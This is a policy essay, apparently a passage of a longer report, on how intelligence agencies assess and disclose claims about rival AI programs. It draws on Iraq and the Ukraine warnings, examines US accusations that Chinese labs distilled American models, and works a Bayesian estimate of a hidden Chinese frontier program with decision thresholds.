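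Iraq was only one reason for the defeat. The Labour opposition wanted to wait for UN inspectors, and many MPs doubted that a few missile strikes would achieve anything. The inspectors confirmed the next month that sarin had been used, though their mandate did not allow them to assign blame. An agency that exaggerates one threat can thus lead the public to underestimate the next one. If Washington made a false claim about Chinese AI in 2027, it might struggle to persuade its allies of a true one in 2030.

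### What Washington and London released before the invasion of Ukraine

In October 2021 American intelligence chiefs told President Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. He sent William Burns, the CIA's director, to Moscow to warn the Russians privately. Over the next few months the American and British governments also published an unusual amount of intelligence.

| Date | Claim | Could outsiders check it then? | What happened |
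|---|---|---|---|
| December 3, 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops | The troops, yes; the plan, no | Russia invaded with a force of roughly that size |
| January 14, 2022 | Russian operatives were ready to stage an attack as a pretext for war | No | Russia's proxies in eastern Ukraine made several doubtful claims of Ukrainian attacks in February |
| January 22 | Moscow was considering the politician Yevhen Murayev as a future leader in Kyiv | No | He denied it, and Russia never took Kyiv |
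| February 3 | Russia was planning a fake video with corpses and actors | No | That video never appeared, but the investigative group Bellingcat found signs that someone had used corpses to stage a roadside bombing |
| February 18 | Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv | Only by waiting | The invasion began on February 24 |

Biden approved the policy. National Security Council officials under Jake Sullivan decided what they wanted to release, and the intelligence agencies, under then-DNI Avril Haines, reviewed it to protect their sources. The officials had learned from Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when Washington kept most of its intelligence secret and Moscow's denials confused the public.

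They protected sources mainly by publishing conclusions without the reports behind them and by using commercial satellite images in place of secret ones, though they showed close allies more. This approach worked well for troop movements but poorly for the alleged fake video. When a reporter asked for evidence of the video, the State Department's spokesman could offer little beyond his own announcement.

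Outsiders could do a lot of checking themselves. Satellite companies sold pictures of Russian camps, and Russians posted videos of tanks on trains. When Moscow announced a partial withdrawal on February 15, new images still showed military activity near the border. Early on February 24, Google Maps showed Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues a traffic jam on a Russian road leading to Ukraine, hours before Putin announced the attack.

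Some allies still did not believe that Russia would invade. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had expected an invasion to be monstrously costly and thought Putin had other options. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv when the war began and had to leave by road. Memories of Iraq contributed to the doubts, but the disagreement was mainly about Putin's intentions, which satellite images could not show.

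The Americans correctly predicted that Russia would invade but underestimated how hard the war would be for it, which the French had foreseen even though they did not expect an invasion. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. In March 2022 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency admitted to senators that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. Analysts had counted Russia's tanks accurately but overestimated what its army could do with them, an error similar to judging an AI laboratory by its chips alone.

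### What the disclosures achieved

The disclosures did not prevent the invasion. They probably made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine for starting the war, because many people had heard about the expected pretexts in advance. American and European officials also credit the disclosures with helping the allies agree on sanctions quickly. Their claim is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from the officials who ran the policy, and a full-scale invasion would have united the allies anyway. The private briefings, which began in November, may have mattered more than the public releases.

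Publicity also had drawbacks for Ukraine. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January 2022 that the warnings were causing panic. He later told The Washington Post that warning the public in October 2021 would have cost the economy $7 billion a month.

If the disclosures had deterred the invasion, they would have looked wrong. Russia could have claimed that it had never planned to invade, and skeptics would have compared Biden's agencies with those of 2002. A government should therefore not judge a warning only by whether the event happened.

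The main claims about Ukraine were easier to check than those about Iraq. Outsiders could see the troops, and events revealed Putin's intentions within weeks. Iraq was said to be hiding its weapons, and inspectors who found none could not prove that none existed. Officials in 2022 knew that they would soon look foolish if they were wrong, which must have made them more careful. A claim that China has a secret AI model would be much more like the claims about Iraq.

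### Accusations against Chinese AI laboratories

American officials' public accusations against Chinese laboratories have mostly been about distillation. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but gave no details. That June an unnamed senior State Department official told a news agency that DeepSeek was helping China's military. The official said the company's name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records linked to the military and the defense industry, a claim that outsiders could at least partly check.

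The evidence became more specific in February 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described what they had detected on their own services. Anthropic gave the most detailed account and named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to Toner (2026). Lawfare noted that Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries.

On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing "foreign entities" mostly based in China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American AI models. He wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*). Anthropic had already published a figure of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so the memo may have repeated the companies' evidence instead of confirming it. On April 22 a House committee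 had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

#### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026. Six days later, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He did not publish that information. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand.

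Some experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two were released so close together (Hamit 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Others pointed to K3's technical innovations and the lack of evidence (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Anthropic's Claude in a significant share of the answers he analyzed, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is decent evidence that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. It does not show that the text came from Fable, and Moonshot could have picked up some of it from the open internet. Anthropic could help settle the matter by releasing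 dated records of the suspicious accounts.

#### The September advisory

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the fullest official accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies, listed the American models each had allegedly copied, and described the intermediaries that disguised the requests. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* described the advisory as adding evidence for earlier accusations. But the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly list models and skills, without showing how the agencies know this.

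Public release dates conflict with the DeepSeek entry. According to the agencies, DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, which could explain some of the later models on the list, but not those released after the stated period. The agencies may have given the wrong end date. The mistake does not clear DeepSeek, but it makes the rest of the list harder to accept without supporting evidence.

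The agencies also wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as ICD 203 defines it, they meant a probability of 55–80%. But American officials had raised distillation with Chinese regulators in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, so some Chinese officials knew about the accusation by September. Whether Beijing ordered particular campaigns, or knew of them while they were happening, would matter much more.

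The boldest claim was that distillation formed the "critical core" of these companies' work, which the agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence of importance. If the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would contain 32 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported using to train Qwen3. But a small amount of excellent data can matter a lot late in training. Reuters describes a Chinese university team that further trained an Alibaba model on only 10,750 examples, built from the answers of OpenAI's o1.

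That example comes from a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. The review is good independent evidence that distilling American models is common in China, but the records cannot show how much the leading laboratories depend on distillation. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

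China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless but also described distillation as common practice, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The two governments therefore disagree partly about the facts and partly about whether distillation is theft. The US issued its April memo shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing and its September advisory shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, as Rozen and Vicens (2026) pointed out in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*. The visits could have influenced how strongly officials worded the claims, but they don't make the claims less likely to be true.

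### Which AI claims outsiders could check

| Claim | What outsiders could check | What they could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| A released Chinese model matches the best American ones | Its performance on private tests | Whether the laboratory has a better model |
| A laboratory distilled an American model | Similar wording, how the model identifies itself, and release dates | How much the copying helped |
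| A company trains models on banned chips at a named site | The building, its power supply and some shipping records | Which chips are inside, and who is using them |
| A laboratory stole an American model's weights | Very little | Almost everything, unless the victim releases its evidence |
| A laboratory has a secret model that can improve itself | Almost nothing | Whether the model exists |

NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) suggests looking for traces of one model's language in another, but notes that probably only the victim would notice if a model's weights were stolen. The most alarming claims about AI are therefore mostly the hardest to check.

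A government that publishes an intelligence estimate of a rival's AI program should let independent experts with security clearances examine the evidence and say publicly whether they agree. It should also state the main doubt in the same sentence as the claim, so that a headline writer would have to remove it deliberately. "One untested source claims that a Chinese laboratory has a self-improving model" would be harder to exaggerate than "China has a self-improving model" with a caveat on page 12.

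The agency can also check a claim against later events, as happened in Ukraine. If it believes the source, it could predict that the laboratory will release a model with a particular ability by June. Publishing the prediction might lead the laboratory to change its plans, so the agency should first give a dated copy to Congress's intelligence committees and publish it only after June.

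## A worked estimate of a rival's frontier AI program

American intelligence agencies have published little about Chinese AI, and no estimate of the odds that China will overtake the United States. An example with invented numbers can show what such an estimate might look like and how much it could guide a president who fears the worst.

### What American intelligence has said in public

The agencies' main public statement is the Annual Threat Assessment, which they are required by law to give Congress. In March 2025 they reported that China was seeking to become the top AI power by 2030, according to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*.

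A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) devoted about a page to AI. It called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space", repeated the 2030 goal, and credited China's large talent pool, datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. Elsewhere it said Beijing was trying to depend less on the United States for semiconductors and AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that AI was far more prominent than in the 2024 and 2025 editions.

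In these passages, the agencies give no probability or level of confidence and do not mention AGI. They report China's goals, which Beijing has itself announced, but not how likely China is to achieve them. They were more forthcoming on other subjects in the same document. They judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027", and projected that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from over 3,000 to over 16,000 by 2035.

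The difference may be justified, because the assessment mostly covers the coming year and the National Intelligence Council offers officials more detail in secret. The Council may well have given them unpublished odds on Chinese AI.

Officials' remarks have been no more precise. In prepared testimony of March 18, 2026, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard discussed risks that would remain "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." She did not say how likely she thought this was. On October 16 her successor, Jay Clayton, told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "all have significant technical capability" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). That remark does not distinguish China's capability from North Korea's.

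Even a simple attribution can be hard to confirm. Defense One reported that Gabbard told senators about a "China-run" extortion scheme that used an AI tool in August 2025. In her published prepared testimony, she blamed only "cyber actors". She may have named China aloud, or the reporter may have inferred it.

### Critics and proposals

Some critics think the agencies are too relaxed. Montgomery and Yang (2026) argued in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the assessment underestimated America's adversaries, and that those adversaries are counting on Washington to keep doing so. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. But their complaints were about cyber operations, Taiwan and Europe, and they praised the treatment of AI. The agencies had not published an AI estimate, so it would have been difficult to argue that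 their estimate was too low.

In August 2026, CNAS made a more practical proposal that the government develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI, along with key performance thresholds for frontier systems. Tracking chips, electricity and researchers would help analysts estimate what China could build. The thresholds would give them specific capabilities to look for, such as running a month-long research project alone.

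CNAS also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, or both have it. A president would need different policies in each phase and would depend on intelligence to know which phase the competition was in.

Its proposed exercise on when to intervene against China has a precedent in a series of RAND exercises, in which participants play the president's senior national security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how each defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

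CNAS could improve on this by giving one group of players an intelligence estimate that puts the chance of a Chinese breakthrough at 3%, and another group an estimate that puts it at 38%. The organizers could then see whether the number affected what the players did. If it did not, better estimates would be of limited use.

### Choosing a starting probability

The example question is whether China has a hidden program at or beyond the frontier, meaning one whose best model is unavailable to outsiders and at least as capable as the best American model, including unreleased ones. The probabilities and costs that follow are illustrative.

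The example starts at 5%, before any search for the program. It starts low partly because China's best public models are roughly six to eight months behind American ones, so a hidden program would have to be well ahead of everything Chinese companies have released. Most experts also doubt that China is pursuing AGI at all, according to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. It points out that China's AI+ plan of August 2025 sets targets for adoption, 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, rather than for building the most advanced models.

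But the same commentary mentions an important gap in the evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, found little sign of an AGI effort directed from the top, but acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector. A secret program would quite likely be in that sector.

A careful analyst could defend 2% or 10% instead, since ICD 203 does not give analysts a method for choosing a starting figure.

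### What an empty search proves

The agencies now search for the program with satellites, intercepts, shipping records and human sources, and find nothing. How reassuring this is depends on how good the search was, as with Syria's missing reprocessing plant. The example assumes that the search would miss a real program 60% of the time. If no program existed, it would find nothing 98% of the time and produce a false alarm the other 2%, perhaps by mistaking a bank's data center for a secret laboratory.

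The 60% chance that the search misses a hidden program is an average for two kinds of program. Out of 1,000 imaginary cases, China has a hidden program in 50. In 30 of these, it has trained its own model in huge data centers, and the search misses 40% of them, or 12. In the other 20, it has stolen an American model or found a much more efficient training method, and the search misses 90%, or 18. The search therefore misses 30 of the 50 programs, or 60%.

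In the 950 cases without a program, the search finds nothing in 931 and gives a false alarm in 19. It finds nothing in 961 cases altogether, and a program exists in 30 of those:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.030 ÷ 0.961 = 3.1%

The search found nothing, which lowered the estimate by only about two percentage points but changed what the agencies should look for next. Programs using stolen models or new methods made up 20 of the original 50 but make up 18 of the remaining 30, so a well-placed source would probably be more useful than another round of satellite pictures.

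If the search had found signs of a program, the probability that the program existed would have been 51%, because 20 of the 39 alarms would have been real. The president should have regarded its existence as about as likely as not until someone confirmed it independently.

#### Treating silence as concealment

Some analysts would dismiss the empty search because a well-hidden program would leave no signs. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a blog post, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that Beijing Military City, a complex in the southwest of the capital, could hide an AGI data center. The post cites the site's vast size, heavy guard, and indications of construction underground, where satellites cannot see, but an ordinary military headquarters would also have these features.

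An analyst who assumes perfect concealment is changing the miss rate from 60% to 100%:

(0.05 × 1.00) ÷ (0.05 × 1.00 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.050 ÷ 0.981 = 5.1%

The estimate stays at about 5%, which is reasonable if the search could not have found the program. But then any signs it did find would have to be false alarms, and the analyst should ignore those too. An analyst who dismisses a lack of evidence but accepts every suspicious sign can only raise the estimate, which is close to how many officials reasoned about Iraq.

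#### Starting from 50%

An analyst who is convinced that Beijing must be racing for AGI might start at 50%. The same empty search then gives a very different answer:

(0.50 × 0.60) ÷ (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.98) = 0.30 ÷ 0.79 = 38%

The analyst's estimate would fall to 5% only after six independent searches had found nothing. Real searches are seldom independent; for example, a satellite that cannot detect an underground hall in March will not detect it in June either.

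The table gives each result in the form ICD 203 requires.

| Start | Search result | New probability | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing found; the search misses 60% of programs | 3.1% | There is almost no chance (about 3%) that China has a hidden program at or beyond the frontier. |
| 5% | Nothing found; the analyst assumes perfect concealment | 5.1% | It is very unlikely (about 5%) that China has such a program. |
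| 50% | Nothing found; the search misses 60% of programs | 38% | It is unlikely (about 38%) that China has such a program. |
| 5% | Signs found | 51% | There is a roughly even chance (about 51%) that China has such a program. |

Each judgment would also need a separate statement of confidence:

> We have low confidence in this judgment because we have little evidence for our starting probability and can only guess how often our search would miss a real program.

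The analysts should also report the other starting point and the estimate it leads to. A president would probably feel reassured by reading either "almost no chance" or "unlikely" alone, though the second probability is 12 times the first. If he reads that the same search leads to an estimate of 3% or 38%, depending on what the analysts believed beforehand, he can ask them why they believed it.

### When a leader would act on 3%

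Even a careful estimate of 3% might not stop a president from acting. Suppose he puts the loss from a hidden Chinese program at 100 units, and believes that he could prevent all of it by taking some action that costs two units, one fiftieth as much. If he does nothing, his expected loss is 100 units multiplied by the probability that the program exists. He does better to act whenever that is more than two units:

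probability × 100 > 2, so probability > 2%

At a probability of 3.1%, he expects to lose 3.1 units by waiting and 2 by acting, so he acts, even though there is a 97% chance that the program does not exist. Neither he nor his analysts made a worst-case error, since they all understand that the program is improbable.

The decision also depends on very small differences in the estimate. A second independent search that found nothing would lower it from 3.1% to 1.9%, low enough that the president should hold back. Nobody can estimate a secret program that precisely. ICD 203 uses "almost no chance" for both figures, so he could not tell from the wording alone which side of his threshold he was on.

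Analysts who knew the threshold could change the decision by adjusting their estimate by a single point, and nobody could prove them wrong. DNI Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This is a particular concern because Clayton will probably know what his colleagues want to do before he gives them the odds.

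#### Whether acting would work, and what it would cost

The 2% threshold assumes the action is certain to work. If a search finds nothing, the president does not know where the program is, so he has no target to sabotage or bomb. Even if he finds a data center, the laboratory may already have copied its model elsewhere. If the action works only a quarter of the time, its expected benefit falls to a quarter, and the threshold rises from 2% to 8%.

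The assumed harm from acting is even more doubtful if the action is an attack. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, pointed out in response to CNAS that China and the United States are both nuclear powers. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making an attack look reckless, but it is right about the danger. If bombing had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and the war would be five times as bad as the feared loss, that risk alone would amount to an expected loss of 50 units.

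Each action therefore needs its own threshold, equal to its cost divided by the loss it would be expected to prevent. The values below are guesses.

| Action | Cost, if the feared loss is 100 | Chance that it works | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original assumption | 2 | 100% | 2% |
| Strengthen the defenses of American networks | 0.1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Speed up American AI work by cutting safety tests | 4 | 40% | 10% |
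| Sabotage the program by cyberattack | 10 | 25% | 40% |
| Bomb the data centers | 50 | 50% | 100% |

On these numbers, a president who read the 3% estimate would only strengthen network defenses. One who read the 38% estimate would also cut safety tests, although the search results were the same in both cases. Sabotage would become worthwhile only if the search found signs of a program and raised the estimate to 51%. Bombing would never be worthwhile, because even if analysts were certain the program existed, the benefits would only equal the harms.

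The feared loss is also uncertain, since AGI might not give China a decisive advantage. If the real loss were a fifth of what the president fears, every threshold would be five times as high, so the original 2% would become 10%.

Better network defenses would also help against other threats, so their threshold should arguably be even lower. And if a Chinese lead really would be permanent, the president might accept large costs to prevent it. But he should also consider that if Washington sped up its own program because of a 3% chance, China might respond by starting the hidden program that the analysts thought it probably did not have.

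### Whether AI is easier to judge than Iraq's weapons

The example assumes that a search would miss 60% of hidden programs. Whether this is too pessimistic depends partly on how AI compares with the weapons that agencies already try to track.

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Usually large: reactors or enrichment plants | Often small, especially for biological work | Very large for training a model, small for storing a copy |
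| Overlap with civilian industry | Partial | Extensive | Almost complete |
| Testing by outsiders | They can detect most test explosions | They rarely get a sample | Easy for released models, impossible for hidden ones |
| Agreed threshold | A working bomb, or enough material for one | Possession for use as a weapon | None |
| International inspectors | Yes, where governments admit them | Yes for chemical sites; none with routine access to biological ones | None |
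| How long an estimate stays useful | Often years | Often years | Perhaps months |

#### Why it may be easier

The best argument for optimism is that China's released models give analysts a fair idea of what the same engineers could achieve in secret. In 2002, analysts had no comparable public releases from which to judge Iraq's weapons programs.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. Iraq could have hidden a stock of chemical shells in a few warehouses, but a data center with 100,000 chips needs about as much power as a small city.

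Analysts can also notice when well-known Chinese researchers stop publishing. Analysts knew much less about the people who would have worked on Iraqi biological weapons.

#### Why it may be harder

The main problem is that a model is software. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A rival that stole one could skip training, the stage most visible to satellites. It would still need a lot of chips to serve many users, but an ordinary commercial data center could supply them.

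The field also changes quickly. If there were a 0.5% chance each month that China would start a successful hidden program, the estimate of 3.1% would rise to 6% in six months without any new evidence. The analysts would then have to replace "almost no chance" with "very unlikely". A hidden model that matched the best American one in January could also be well behind by June.

Nobody has agreed on what would count as a decisive system, either. Experts at a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought definitions based on test scores were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes. These are better questions, but two analysts could still disagree about how much research a system must automate to qualify.

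The U.S. government has made the vocabulary more ambiguous. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The administration still has to propose a definition. Until it does, an official report that China has "Super Intelligence" could mean either that China has built a machine smarter than any human or that it has ordinary AI, such as chatbots.

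#### How the arguments balance

It seems easier to judge whether China has trained a frontier model in its own data centers than it was to judge Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. A 40% miss rate may even be too high for that kind of program. If China has stolen a model or found a much more efficient method, the problem is closer to finding a biological weapons program, which can fit inside an ordinary laboratory.

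After decades of watching foreign biological weapons programs, the U.S. Intelligence Community could say in 2026 only that China, North Korea and Russia "probably" still have the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional biological agents. It also acknowledged that dual-use technologies make new weapons harder to detect. Analysts trying to find a stolen AI model should expect at least as much uncertainty.

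They will also have to work without inspectors. In the same assessment, the agencies complained that Iran had refused to let international inspectors into key nuclear facilities. That refusal was informative because Iran had agreed to inspections. China has made no such agreement about its AI laboratories, and its refusal to admit foreign inspectors would be weak evidence, since any American company with a secret model would also refuse.
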